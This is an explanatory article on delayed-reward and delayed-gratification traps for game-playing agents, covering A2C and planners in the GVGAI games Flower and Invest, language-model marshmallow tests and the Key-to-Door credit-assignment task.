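An agent that discounts future rewards steeply has a good reason to pick early. With the uneven stages in the table, taking 1 point every ten steps is better than taking 10 points every thirty if the discount factor is below about 0.91. At 0.99, a common setting, waiting is worth three times as much as picking early.

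The stages also affect how far ahead a planning agent must look. If the flower's value rose a little at every step, an agent that looked only two steps ahead would see that picking later gives a larger reward, and it would keep waiting until the flower was full-grown. In a game with stages, the value stays flat between jumps, so an agent next to a flower worth 1 point sees a reason to wait only if the next jump falls within its planning horizon.

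### Patient planners and slow ones

In the main 2018 experiment, 133 of 360 runs (37 percent) reached 30 points. Seven agents succeeded in all ten of their runs, and 14 succeeded in none. The second experiment had 25 agents, and 194 of 500 runs (39 percent) succeeded.

The 30-point standard is lenient, since three full-grown flowers meet it. Anderson and colleagues describe waiting for the full 10 points as the rational solution, but a run could pass with many half-grown flowers.

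The 2019 study used a level with several seeds and reported average scores. The last column below gives the same agents' results in the second 2018 experiment, where they had one seed.

| Agent | Average score, several seeds (2019) | Runs with 30 points or more, one seed (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| aStar | 604.99 | 20 of 20 |
| sampleMCTS | 392.73 | – |
| Return42 | 329.73 | 20 of 20 |
| YBCriber | 300.73 | 0 of 20 |
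| NovelTS | 298.51 | 0 of 20 |
| A2C | 228.86 | – |
| greedySearch | 6.83 | 0 of 20 |

The agent aStar, which uses the classic A* path-finding algorithm, did best by a wide margin. Its average score equals the value of about 60 full-grown flowers. On the first level of *DeceptiCoins*, it took the better path in only 4 of 20 runs, so it doesn't seem to plan ahead unusually well in general.

The agent greedySearch earned less than the value of one full-grown flower. It may have kept picking worthless seeds, or picked a flower and then stood on the square, where nothing could grow. As in *DeceptiCoins*, the score alone doesn't show which happened.

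YBCriber and NovelTS never reached 30 points with one seed, but averaged about 300 with several. The games may have differed in length or other details, but the layout could also explain part of the gap. An agent with one flower has nothing else to collect, so if it can't see the next jump in value, it may pick over and over. An agent with several flowers has to walk between them, so each one gets time to grow without the agent having to choose to wait.

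Bontrager and colleagues give a similar warning about the planning agents that beat A2C, which they think probably didn't grasp the problem and were "simply much worse at collecting the flowers". The score of sampleMCTS fits this explanation. Anderson and colleagues list its simulations as ten moves long, so unless the stages are very short, the simulations often end before waiting brings any benefit. *Butterflies* had the same weakness as a test of patience, since clumsy agents also scored well there.

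A better test would record each flower's age when the agent picked it and whether the agent had passed up earlier chances to pick it. This would distinguish an agent that waits beside a half-grown flower from one that arrives late because it got lost.

### How practice lowered A2C's score

The learning agent A2C at first moved at random and reached flowers only occasionally, so many of them had time to grow. Its score rose as it learned where they were. It then settled on a circuit through all the flowers, and as it completed the circuit faster, its score fell because each flower had less time to grow before the agent reached it. Bontrager and colleagues confirmed this by watching replays. Anderson describes an early spike in the score followed by a drop to far below where it was when training began.

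Suppose a level has four flowers that grow in the uneven stages from the table. An agent that completes a lap in 32 steps picks all four at full value, for 40 points a lap or 1.25 points per step. If it shortens the lap to 24 steps, each flower is worth only 3 points and the rate falls to 0.5 points per step. If it shortens the lap to nine steps, it picks only seeds, which are worth nothing.

With steady growth, the faster laps would have done little harm. Each flower would be worth less, but the agent would pick proportionally more of them. For an agent with a ten-step lap, the step lost at each square would reduce growing time by only about a tenth. A large fall in A2C's score is therefore further evidence that the game's stages are uneven.

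Bontrager and colleagues explain that the agent doesn't slow down because, as it updates its expected reward for its new speed, it loses track of the higher rewards it earned when it was slower. The A2C formula suggests how this happens. If the critic's estimate is 10 at first, a young flower worth 3 points falls well short of it, so the agent becomes less likely to pick early. As the agent keeps arriving early, the estimate falls towards 3, and A2C stops making early picks less likely.

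Trying short waits doesn't help much either. If a flower will be worth 3 points for another eight steps, pausing for one step earns nothing extra and delays every other harvest. The agent would have to pause for eight steps in a row to see any benefit, but A2C's updates include only five steps of actual rewards. For later rewards, they rely on the critic's estimates, which are based on what the agent earned by hurrying.

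This differs from the frozen lake, where some learners may never have found the larger reward. A2C very probably picked full-grown flowers early in training, when it was slow to reach them. As it got better at walking, it arrived sooner and picked them before they were full-grown.

### Delayed gratification as a separate kind of trap

The 2018 paper groups *Flower* with delayed rewards. Bontrager and colleagues put it in a separate category, delayed gratification, and use "delayed reward" for cases like *Invest*, where the reward comes long after the action that earned it. In *Flower*, the reward arrives as soon as the agent picks. An agent can easily learn that picking earns points, but it also has to learn that the number of points depends on how long it waited.

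The paper's other example of delayed gratification is *WaferThinMints*. In the 2019 version, a waiter walks around leaving more mints on the floor, and eating a tenth mint kills the agent and costs it 20 points. An agent that eats nine mints early spends the rest of the game in danger, because the waiter can box it in so that its only way out is over another mint. The best plan is to avoid the mints at first and eat nine near the end.

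A2C instead ran straight to the room with the first mints. After eating those, it tried to avoid the rest until it got trapped. It averaged −6.21 points, the lowest score of the seven agents, while NovelTS averaged 8.75. The comparison is harsh on A2C, which was still improving when training stopped and had no forward model to check whether the next mint was fatal.

The two games reward waiting for different reasons. A flower gains value with age, whereas a mint is always worth 1 point and waiting only shortens the time at risk. An agent could therefore learn patience in one game without learning anything useful for the other.

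### From children to language models

Bontrager and colleagues compare A2C's behaviour in *Flower* with a psychology experiment that Walter Mischel and colleagues published in 1972. The experimenter left a young child alone with a treat, such as a marshmallow. The child could eat it at any time, or get a second one by waiting until the experimenter came back. Later versions varied what the children thought about. They waited less time when they concentrated on the treat's taste and smell, and longer when they thought about its shape or had something to distract them.

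A child who doubts that the experimenter will bring a second marshmallow has little reason to put off eating the first, so eating it isn't necessarily short-sighted. Later research found that children's beliefs about the reliability of their surroundings affect how long they wait.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) turns the experiment into a test for language-model agents. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. At each step, the agent is told how many minutes have passed and chooses either to wait or to eat the marshmallow. Eating earns 1 point and ends the run. An agent that never eats earns 2 points after 19 further steps. The minutes are simulated, so waiting a minute means only one more exchange of text.

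With a fixed discount factor γ, waiting is better from the start if 2γ¹⁹ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.964. Without discounting, waiting is always better.

The instructions describe the larger reward, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a follow-up with eight models, prints the rules, under which an agent that lasts the full time gets two marshmallows. An agent can work out the best plan by comparing two numbers in its instructions, but it has to stick to that plan at every step.

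Manakina and colleagues varied four features of the test:

- The agent either saw what the others in its group had done or saw only its own history.
- Its instructions gave it the age of a child, an adult or a senior, or no age.
- They also described it as craving sweets, liking them or being neutral about them, or left this out.
- A tool for putting questions to itself was either compulsory or optional.

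The combinations make 64 conditions. Each trial had six agents, and there were 50 trials per condition, for a total of 19,200 runs.

### Who ate the marshmallow

Overall, 12.5 percent of the agents ate at the first opportunity, another 11.6 percent ate later, and 75.9 percent waited to the end. After the first decision, the chance of eating averaged less than 1 percent per step.

The researchers compared conditions by estimating how much each feature changed the odds that an agent still waiting would eat at the next step. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature had no effect, and a ratio above 1 means it made eating more likely. The table also gives the results for the eight models.

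| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing peers, against seeing them | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Compulsory questions, against optional ones | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Child, against adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior, against adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets, against craves them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets, against craves them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| No stated craving or liking, against craves them | 0.19 | 0.24 |

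Seeing peers made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents less likely to wait to the end, as did compulsory self-questioning. Both effects are small in absolute terms. Of the agents that saw their peers, 75.4 percent waited to the end, compared with 76.3 percent of those that didn't. When self-questioning was compulsory, 74.1 percent waited, compared with 77.6 percent when it was optional.

The odds ratios look larger than these gaps because they compare agents with the same assigned character. If a character nearly always waits or nearly always eats, the other features can't change the total much.

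The assigned characters have a much larger effect. If an adult had a 0.1 percent chance of eating at each step, an odds ratio of 66.3 would give a child about a 6 percent chance. Over 20 steps, about 2 percent of the adults and 72 percent of the children would eat.

Manakina and colleagues suggest that compulsory questioning may draw attention to the temptation when it matters most. This would match the finding that children waited less when they thought about the taste. Alternatively, an agent that has to write more may also write more about being a child or craving sweets, and this text may then influence its answer. The published results don't separate the two explanations. The follow-up found a smaller effect of compulsory questions, with an odds ratio of 1.10, so the effect isn't equally strong in every model.

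The peer effect disappeared across the eight models, although agents that could see their peers sometimes mentioned them. Bogdanov and colleagues classified the last reasoning each agent wrote before eating, and in the groups with visible peers, 5 percent of these passages cited what the others had done. Agents can therefore cite a reason more often without any change in how often they eat.

The eight-model study is probably not an independent check on the original result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because it seems to include the original study's data. Both papers report 15 invalid runs. The original reports 4,619 early eaters, and the eight-model study reports 4,545 classified cases from the same model. The eight-model study left out a few hundred unclear cases across all models, which could explain the difference.

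### A median that cannot be a median

Manakina and colleagues report a median time to eating of 14.8 minutes. This can't be the median from an ordinary survival analysis, which is the time by which half of the agents have eaten, because three quarters of them never ate. It can't be the median among those that did eat either, because more than half of them ate at the first opportunity.

A likely explanation comes from a table in the follow-up, which labels a similar set of medians as averages across conditions. If the first study used the same method, the researchers found the median for each of the 64 conditions, treating agents that never ate as having lasted to the limit, and then averaged those medians. For example, 48 conditions with a median of 19 minutes and 16 with a median of 2 minutes would average 14.75 minutes, so an agent that eats after about 15 minutes may not be typical of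 any condition.

The follow-up's overall eating rate seems to come from the same sort of averaging. Bogdanov and colleagues report 17.6 percent, but their counts of 14,025 early eaters in 84,540 runs work out to 16.6 percent. They also say that a median of 17 minutes applies to the agents that ate, but it can't if it is an average that includes the agents that waited.

Manakina and colleagues report a second figure of 14.8, the average number of minutes that agents waited, and this one makes sense. The 75.9 percent of agents that lasted all 19 minutes contribute 14.4 minutes to the average. The rest contribute only about 0.4 minutes, so those that ate after the first opportunity must have done so within a few minutes on average.

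Short-sightedness, in the sense of steeply discounting later rewards, could explain why an agent eats at the first step, but not why it waits for several minutes and then eats. An agent with a fixed discount factor should eat at once or never, because if it values two marshmallows in 19 steps more than one now, it should value two in five steps even more. The same is true of hyperbolic discounting, a pattern that economists use for people who discount short delays especially steeply. Random variation could explain the late eating, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and even a small chance of eating at each step adds up over 20 decisions.

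### Role-play or short-sightedness?

Nearly all of the agents with no stated age or attitude to sweets waited to the end. The model could evidently follow the rules and wait for 19 steps, but it mostly stopped doing so when its instructions gave it a character.

This suggests role-play more than a short horizon. A child who craves sweets might well eat the marshmallow immediately, so if the agent takes its instructions as a request to behave like that child, eating is a reasonable way to follow them. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between characters may reflect objectives that the prompts created. An agent with such an objective, like the steep discounter at the gate, takes the small reward because of the goal it was given, and a longer horizon wouldn't change its choice.

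The reasons agents wrote before eating fit their roles. Among agents playing children, 54 percent of these passages were mainly about impulse or craving and 12 percent about costs and benefits. Among those playing seniors, 19 percent were mainly about impulse or craving and 64 percent about costs and benefits. Late in the test, agents more often cited boredom or exhaustion, although a language model doesn't tire of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing how people write about self-control. They also warn that such passages may not show what caused the decision.

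Only 1.6 percent of the passages showed confusion about the rules, while 34 percent gave a cost-benefit argument for eating. The cost-benefit arguments are the best candidates for real short-sightedness, because the rules guarantee that waiting earns more. An agent that argues for eating must either have compared the rewards incorrectly or considered something else, such as the effort of waiting. Some of the arguments may also reflect the role the agent was playing, since agents playing seniors used them often.

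One objection to the role-play explanation is that the agents also knew the rules of the task. A designer who assigns a character to an agent, perhaps only to set its tone, may still expect it to go for the larger payoff and so count early eating as a failure. But the printed excerpts of the instructions don't specify whether the character or the payoff should come first. Manakina and colleagues could have tested this by telling some agents to speak as a child while collecting as many marshmallows as possible. If those agents had waited, the early eating would have come from the role.

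The near-perfect waiting without a character is also weak evidence of foresight. A language model has probably seen many accounts of the famous marshmallow experiment in which waiting is the admirable choice, and an agent could repeat that choice without comparing the rewards. Changing the payoff would help distinguish repetition from foresight. If waiting earned only half a marshmallow, an agent that compared the rewards would eat at once, while one repeating the familiar story might still wait. Manakina and colleagues kept the rewards at 1 and 2 throughout.

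## Invest: a payment that comes long after the action

*Invest*, another game in the 2018 suite, delays the reward, while *Flower* gives the agent its points as soon as it picks. In *Invest*, the agent first gives up points, then gets a larger number back 30 to 90 steps later. By then it may be doing something unrelated on the other side of the level, so it can receive the larger reward many times without learning what earned it.

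### Three bankers

The player starts with no points and can collect a few coins worth 1 point each. Three bankers stand in the top half of the level. When the player steps onto a banker, it takes some points and disappears, then returns with the repayment after a fixed delay. The player wins by lasting until time runs out, which happens after 1,500 steps according to Anderson's thesis.

Bontrager and colleagues give the following terms for the version they used in 2019. The last two columns follow from them.

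| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in steps | Profit | Profit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 0.133 |
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.067 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 0.056 |

Red earns twice as much per step as green, and blue earns slightly less than green. With 15 points, the player can invest with all three at once, and the best plan is to reinvest with each banker as soon as it comes back. If walking took no time, the player could make a profit of 200 points from red, 100 from green and 80 from blue in 1,500 steps.

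The terms differ in the 2018 paper, where Anderson and colleagues write that green returns 8 points instead of 5, repayments come at a random time, and a player whose score falls below zero loses. If green's delay was already 30 steps, a return of 8 would make it the best banker, with a profit of 0.167 per step. The random timing may have been intended but never implemented. Anderson writes in the thesis that the game description language couldn't produce random repayments at random times, and lists the same fixed terms as the 2019 paper.

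### How a learning agent passes credit back

To learn to invest, an agent has to distinguish reward from value. Stepping onto the green banker gives a reward of −3, but the value of doing so is the return the agent can expect afterwards, which may well be positive. Bista's textbook lists confusing the two as the first practical pitfall of learning from delayed rewards.

Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of a situation by waiting until the game ends, adding up the rewards that followed the situation, and averaging these totals over many games. It can handle any delay, but each total includes all the other rewards from the rest of the game. A single green investment changes the total by 2 points, while the other investments and coins may change it by dozens, so the agent needs many games to detect the investment's effect.

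Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with what it now knows:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the situation the agent was in, r is the reward it just received, and V(s′) is the estimated value of its new situation. The difference δ is the temporal-difference error. The agent raises V(s) a little if δ is positive, which means things turned out better than estimated, and lowers it if δ is negative.

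The agent corrects its table in the same way as Q-learning, so the value of a late reward spreads back only one step each time the agent repeats its route.

A multi-step return speeds this up by counting several actual rewards before it relies on an estimate:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

This is the temporal-difference target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo total when n covers the rest of the game. A larger n carries rewards back further in a single update, but it also includes more of the unrelated events in between. In the 2019 study, A2C used n = 5.

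### How A2C changes its choices

In this notation, A2C's advantage is A = G − V(s), where the critic provides V. The actor uses the advantage to adjust its action probabilities.

The actor gives every action a preference, h, and the probability of an action is proportional to eʰ. After the agent takes an action that had probability p, the basic update adds αA(1 − p) to that action's preference, where α is the learning rate. It subtracts αAq from the preference of each other action, where q is that other action's probability.

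Suppose an agent next to the green banker has a 50 percent chance of stepping onto it and a 50 percent chance of staying off. With α at 0.1, an advantage of −3 lowers the probability of investing to about 43 percent. An advantage of +0.7 would raise it to about 52 percent. In a neural network, the preferences for different situations depend on the same weights, so each update also affects choices in similar-looking situations.

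### One green investment, step by step

Suppose the critic's estimates all start at zero. The agent steps onto the green banker and then follows the same route until the repayment arrives.

The five-step return for investing is −3, plus four rewards of zero, plus γ⁵V(s₅), where s₅ is the situation five steps later. V(s₅) is still zero, so the advantage is −3 and A2C makes investing less likely.

The agent receives 5 points thirty steps after it invests. By then, A2C has already processed the investment step and discarded it. It instead credits the last few moves before the reward, perhaps a walk along a wall, and the critic's estimates for those positions rise.

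If the agent invests again and takes the same route, the estimates rise for positions five steps further back. With a critic that keeps a separate estimate for each position, this rise first reaches the investment on the seventh attempt. The first six green investments therefore count as pure losses, as do the first 12 with red and the first 18 with blue. In the two-option example, six consecutive advantages of −3 reduce the probability of investing from 50 percent to about 8 percent. The agent then invests less often, so credit moves back to the investment more slowly.

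The critic must learn most of the payment's value before either green or red looks worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.99, a payment of 5 points that is 25 steps away is worth 3.89. V(s₅) has to reach 3.15 to make up for the 3 points spent on green, so the critic must have learned about 81 percent of the payment's value. For red, the figure is 85 percent.

The critic also has to recognise from the screen that a payment is due. A learning agent in this framework receives only the pixels, the change in score and whether it has won or lost (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*). *Invest* has no visible countdown, and the only sign of a pending repayment is that a small figure is missing from the top half of the level.

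If the critic doesn't account for pending repayments, it gives a position the same estimate whether or not a repayment is coming. Repayments then raise its estimates a little everywhere, including for situations in which the agent hasn't invested. The increases in V(s₅) and V(s) roughly cancel in the advantage, but the loss of 3 points still counts fully against investing.

### What an investment is worth after discounting

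An agent that discounted future rewards enough would not use all three bankers, even if it assigned credit perfectly. Bontrager and colleagues don't state their discount factor, but they say they used the default settings of OpenAI's A2C program. The default is 0.99 in both *def learn()*, a copy of that program's main training function, and Stable Baselines, a related code library.

The paper's description doesn't match the defaults exactly. It gives the learning rate as 0.007, ten times the value in the code. A discount factor of 0.99 is therefore likely but not certain. None of the papers works out what an investment is worth at that factor, but it follows from the bankers' terms:

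| Banker | Value of one investment | Lowest discount factor that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Green | −3 + 5 × 0.99³⁰ = +0.70 | 0.983 |
| Red | −7 + 15 × 0.99⁶⁰ = +1.21 | 0.987 |
| Blue | −5 + 10 × 0.99⁹⁰ = −0.95 | 0.992 |

An agent with this discount factor should invest with green and red but not blue. Giving up blue lowers the final score, but it is correct for the discounted return that A2C was trained to maximize. Giving up red is a mistake because it lowers that discounted return.

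Bontrager and colleagues say that red offers the best payout overall. This is true of the total score, but after discounting, red and green are nearly equal. If an agent could use only one banker and always reinvested immediately, endless green investments would be worth 2.68 points and endless red ones 2.67. A2C's mistake was therefore using green alone when it could have used both, rather than preferring green to red. It lost about half of the available discounted value as a result.

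### Giving up and starting again

At the start of training, A2C moved at random, bumped into all three bankers and got a fairly high score. Its score fell as it learned to avoid the blue banker, then the red, and finally the green. Later it went back to investing with green alone. All five training runs ended with this strategy.

The order matches the length of the delays, from longest to shortest, which fits the idea that credit from a nearer payment reaches the investment more easily. If A2C had reacted only to the size of the immediate loss, it should have dropped red first, then blue, then green. If it had correctly learned the discounted values, it would have dropped only blue. The bankers' positions could also have affected the order, since an agent moving at random may run into some more often than others.

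Another possible explanation is a common preprocessing step. *atari wrappers*, a copy of code that prepares Atari games for learning algorithms, by default replaces each reward with +1, 0 or −1 according to its sign. Bontrager and colleagues used the Atari set-up but don't say whether it included this step. If it did, every investment would give a reward of −1 followed later by +1. After discounting, green would be worth −0.26, red −0.45 and blue −0.60, which also matches the order in which A2C dropped them. But the best policy would then be never to invest, and all five agents returned to green, so the researchers probably left the rewards unchanged.

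A2C could return to green because its default settings include a small bonus for varied choices, so it never completely stops trying other actions. Random moves would occasionally have led to another green investment, and at some point the critic began to predict the repayment.

In *Invest* the score fell first and then partly recovered, whereas in *Flower* it rose early and then fell without recovering. Anderson notes this difference but says more experiments are needed to show whether delayed rewards and delayed gratification always produce it.

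### Planners and the same delay

A2C averaged 69.6 points, the second-highest score of the seven agents.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Return42 | 190.12 |
| A2C | 69.6 |
| aStar | 17.53 |
| YBCriber | 10.91 |
| NovelTS | 4.8 |
| sampleMCTS | 3.5 |
| greedySearch | 1.0 |

Return42 must have used more than the green banker, which yields a profit of at most 100 points in 1,500 steps. Return42 and YBCriber were the only two agents in the comparison that learn rules from the forward model while they play, which could help with an action whose effect comes much later. But YBCriber scored only 10.91, so this doesn't fully explain Return42's success.

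A planning agent doesn't have to solve the credit assignment problem. If it simulates stepping onto a banker and continues for long enough, the simulation will include the repayment. This takes little computing because the repayment arrives whatever the agent does in the meantime. One simulated sequence of 31 steps is enough to show that green makes a profit, whereas in a corridor nearly every sequence of that length would miss the reward. The sample Monte Carlo tree search stops after ten moves, so its simulations normally include only the loss.

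A low score doesn't always mean that an agent refused to invest. With a score of 1.0, greedySearch usually would have had too few points to use the green banker. It seems to have failed at collecting coins, before it could choose whether to keep or invest its points.

In the 2018 experiments, a run counted as rational if the agent invested any amount successfully and didn't lose. In the main experiment, 124 of 360 runs (34 percent) met this standard, with 10 agents meeting it every time and 18 never meeting it. In the experiment with 25 agents, 140 of 500 runs (28 percent) met it.

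The standard is very lenient, since one green investment in 1,500 steps meets it. In the 25-agent experiment, aStar met the standard in all 20 runs, yet in 2019 it averaged only 17.53 points, less than a tenth of Return42's score. Several agents also have conflicting results for *Invest* in the two 2018 tables, so neither success rate is very reliable.

It is easier to tell agents apart by their scores on *Invest*. Anderson and several collaborators measured how much a game's results reveal about which of 27 agents played it. Scores on *Invest* provided 1.62 bits of information, the most of any game in the GVGAI collection, and the next game provided 1.14. Adding win rates didn't change the figure for *Invest*, presumably because almost any agent can win by surviving until time runs out.

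### The walk to the corner

After investing with green, the trained A2C agents ran to a corner on the far right of the level and waited there. When the banker returned, they went back to the banker, reinvested and ran to the corner again. Some agents always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. The agents could have earned more by standing next to the banker.

Each investment earns a profit of 2 points, so the agents' 69.6 points required about 35 investments, or fewer if some of the points came from coins. In a game of 1,500 steps, that is at least 43 steps per investment, although the banker is away for only 30. The agents therefore lost roughly a third of the profit that green could have provided, probably mostly because of the time spent returning from the corner.

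Bontrager and colleagues call this behavior a superstition, after an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes how individual birds developed their own rituals, such as turning counterclockwise, tossing their heads or hopping from side to side. Skinner argued that the food had reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing just before the food arrived.

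In the same way, an A2C agent may have wandered into a corner after investing, received the repayment there, and become more likely to go back. The comparison applies only to the walk, because the investment does cause the repayment. The agent is repaid even if it waits in the wrong place, and Bontrager and colleagues suggest that this leaves little pressure to stop going to the corner.

They offer a second explanation, in which the walk serves as a clock. The time it took to reach the corner correlated with the arrival of the repayment, so an agent could predict the payment from its own position. They suggest that on a larger board the agent might have learned to use the other bankers too, because it could have walked far enough to match their longer delays.

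If the agent always walked the same route after investing, it could tell apart situations that otherwise look alike, because each position on the route would correspond to a specific time until the payment. The critic could then learn a higher value for each successive position, and credit could travel back along the route to the banker.

A clock of this sort would be useful because the network probably had no memory. Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues connected the framework to standard learning software in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018), and they used an image-processing network that carries nothing over from one step to the next. The usual Atari set-up can supply the last four images together, but that covers far fewer than 30 steps.

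Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) also saw memoryless agents keep time by moving. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, they trained agents to measure the gap between two signals on a screen, then wait equally long before looking at a target. The gaps lasted 10 to 100 frames. Agents with a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, instead kept their gaze almost still while measuring the gap, and activity inside the network rose and fell like a counter.

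Agents without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. They moved their gaze along a fixed path after the first signal, then turned onto another path when the second signal came. The distance they had moved along the first path determined how long they waited. Deverett and colleagues compare this with rats that learned to time an interval by going through a fixed series of movements.

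*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer set of timing tasks in a simulated kitchen. In one of them, an agent puts an onion in an oven and can take out the soup only after a hidden timer runs out. Recurrent agents with enough memory managed such tasks, while a memoryless network had limited success. The kitchen has at most 15 squares, so an agent may have had too little room to use a long walk as a clock, although the researchers didn't test this.

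The kitchen also shows that an agent can collect a delayed reward without timing the delay, because it can keep trying the oven until the soup is ready. Pednekar and colleagues detect real timing by recording when an agent starts trying. An agent in *Invest* could also collect its reward without timing, by standing next to the empty square and stepping onto the banker whenever it reappears.

The critic also doesn't strictly need information about how much time is left. Suppose it can detect that the green banker is away but not for how long. Each of the 30 waiting steps then has a one-in-30 chance of being followed by the payment, and one-step temporal-difference learning settles on a value of about 3.9 for waiting, which is more than the 3 points the investment cost. By the same calculation, investing with red is profitable too, and even blue is slightly profitable. A critic that had learned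 what a missing banker means should therefore have kept the agent investing with all three. Since the agent stopped investing with any of them, the critic probably hadn't learned what a missing banker means early in training, and may have come to rely on the agent's position instead.

The evidence favours the clock explanation, but not decisively. Skinner thought his birds' rituals were arbitrary because they differed from bird to bird. The A2C agents differed much less, as all five went to the far right, where the walk is long. But they waited once they reached the corner. If the walk back took about 13 steps, as the scores suggest, the walk there did too, and it covered only about half of the 30-step delay.

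The two explanations are also compatible. Chance could have led each agent to a particular corner, and the agent could have kept going there because the route made the payment predictable. *Making Animals Alcoholic* recounts an objection to Skinner's theory that helps separate the two. The researcher John Falk studied animals that drank just after receiving food, and an accidental reward can't easily explain behavior that comes after it. It could explain why the agent stands in the corner, since the agent is there when the payment arrives. But the agent sets off immediately after investing, about 30 steps before the payment, and that is easier to explain if the critic's estimates have spread back along the route.

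Changing the delay would test whether the agent uses its walk as a clock. If green gave its reward after 20 steps, an agent timing its wait this way should settle on a nearer waiting place, while a purely accidental habit could form anywhere. Adding a visible countdown would test the same idea, because the agent would no longer need to walk to keep time. Bontrager and colleagues don't report either experiment, or one on a larger board.

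### Greedy trap or smoothness trap?

The researchers who built *Invest* have classified it differently. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues classified it as a delayed reward, which they described as a subtype of the greedy trap. Bontrager and colleagues treat delayed reward as a separate category. Anderson's thesis describes *Invest* as a smoothness trap but also lists it among the greed traps.

The disagreement comes partly from a change in definition. In 2018, a smoothness trap meant a good solution hidden among many bad ones, to catch agents that sample only a few possible futures. The thesis adds a second type, in which the agent must make a sacrifice before it can do better. *Invest* clearly fits this second type, since the agent must give up points to earn more.

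But a sacrifice is difficult for a different reason than a hidden solution. After a green investment, almost any sequence of moves leads to the repayment, so a single sampled future will usually include it if it runs for 31 steps, while thousands of ten-step futures will include only losses. *Invest* therefore tests how far ahead a planner looks, as a greedy trap does.

It still isn't a greedy trap in the strict sense. The agent's only alternative to investing is to keep the points it has already earned, and it can still invest them later and get the repayment. Like an impatient player in *Flower*, an agent that puts off investing loses only time.

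A2C's failure fits best in the category of delayed reward. Its discount factor of 0.99 gave future rewards enough weight to make red worthwhile, and it received red's repayments repeatedly in early training. It gave up red anyway, so a higher discount factor would not have been enough. The algorithm also needed a better way to connect the repayment to the investment.

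## The key and the door: crediting an early action past nearer rewards

In *Invest*, the repayment came so long after the investment that the agent had trouble connecting the two. The problem gets worse when unrelated rewards arrive during the delay. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of tasks to study this. In one, Key-to-Door, the agent has to pick up a key, spend half a minute collecting apples, and then use the key to open a door.

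### Key, apples, door

The task takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent first spends five seconds in two small connected rooms, one of which contains a key. Touching the key earns no points. The game then moves the agent to a square field, where it has 30 seconds to collect apples worth 5 points each. Finally, the game moves the agent to a corridor with a locked door. The agent can go through the door and collect 10 points only if it touched the key.

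The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so at least 450 steps separate the key from the door. With a discount factor of 0.998, the 10 points are worth about 4 when the agent could pick up the key. With 0.99, they are worth only 0.11, and with 0.96, about a ten-millionth of a point.

This task isn't a greedy trap in the strict sense, because collecting the apples doesn't rule out the final reward. The agent gets 30 seconds in the field with or without the key, and if it has the key, it can collect every apple and still open the door. It can't go back for the key after leaving the first rooms, but no early reward gives the agent a reason to leave the key behind. The apples only make it harder to learn that picking up the key led to the final reward.

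The final reward is also small compared with the apples. An average field holds 36 apples, worth 180 points in total, so an agent that never learns to use the key still gets about 95 percent of the available points.

### How the apples drown out the key

The number of apples varies from one attempt to the next. The preprint of the study, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, specifies that each of the field's 120 free squares has a 30 percent chance of holding an apple. If the agent collects them all, the variance of its apple score is

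120 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 5² = 630

which is a standard deviation of about 25 points. An agent that learns from its total score is therefore looking for a 10-point effect in a number that typically varies by 25 points for unrelated reasons. Subtracting a critic's estimate removes the average of 180 points but not the random part, because the agent can't know in the first rooms how many apples will appear later.

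The agent also has to learn from individual moves, most of which have a much smaller effect than touching the key. Suppose it gets the key on half of its attempts, and that an early turn to the left raises this chance by 5 percentage points. The turn is worth half a point on average. The door adds 25 to the variance, which brings the total to 655 with the apples. To detect a half-point difference at two standard errors, the agent needs about 42,000 attempts, split evenly between turning left and not. Without the apples, it needs about 1,600.

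Hung and colleagues tested the effect of variance by holding the average apple score at 36 points and changing its spread, making some apples worth more and the rest worth nothing. By their formula, the variance rose from 25 to 349 over four versions of the task. An ordinary agent that didn't discount future rewards learned to fetch the key when the variance was low, but did worse as the variance increased.

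A second comparison separates the effect of the apple reward's variance from the effect of its size. With exactly 36 apples worth 5 points each, the agent learned to fetch the key more slowly than with worthless apples, because its score still varied while it was learning to collect the apples. A random number of apples with the same average harmed learning much more, and continued to do so after the agent had become good at collecting them.

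### Sending value back to a memory

The remedy that Hung and colleagues propose is called Temporal Value Transport. It requires an agent with a searchable memory and works as follows:

1. At every step, the agent compresses what it sees into a list of numbers and stores it.
2. To predict its future reward, the agent searches this memory for relevant moments. The search gives each stored moment a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
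3. In front of the door, the prediction depends on whether the agent has the key, so the network learns to look up the moment when it touched the key.
4. When a search is strong enough to pass a set threshold, the algorithm takes the predicted reward and adds a share of it to the rewards of the remembered moments.
5. The agent then learns from these altered rewards in the usual way.

For a remembered step t, the change is

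new r(t) = r(t) + α × w(t) × V

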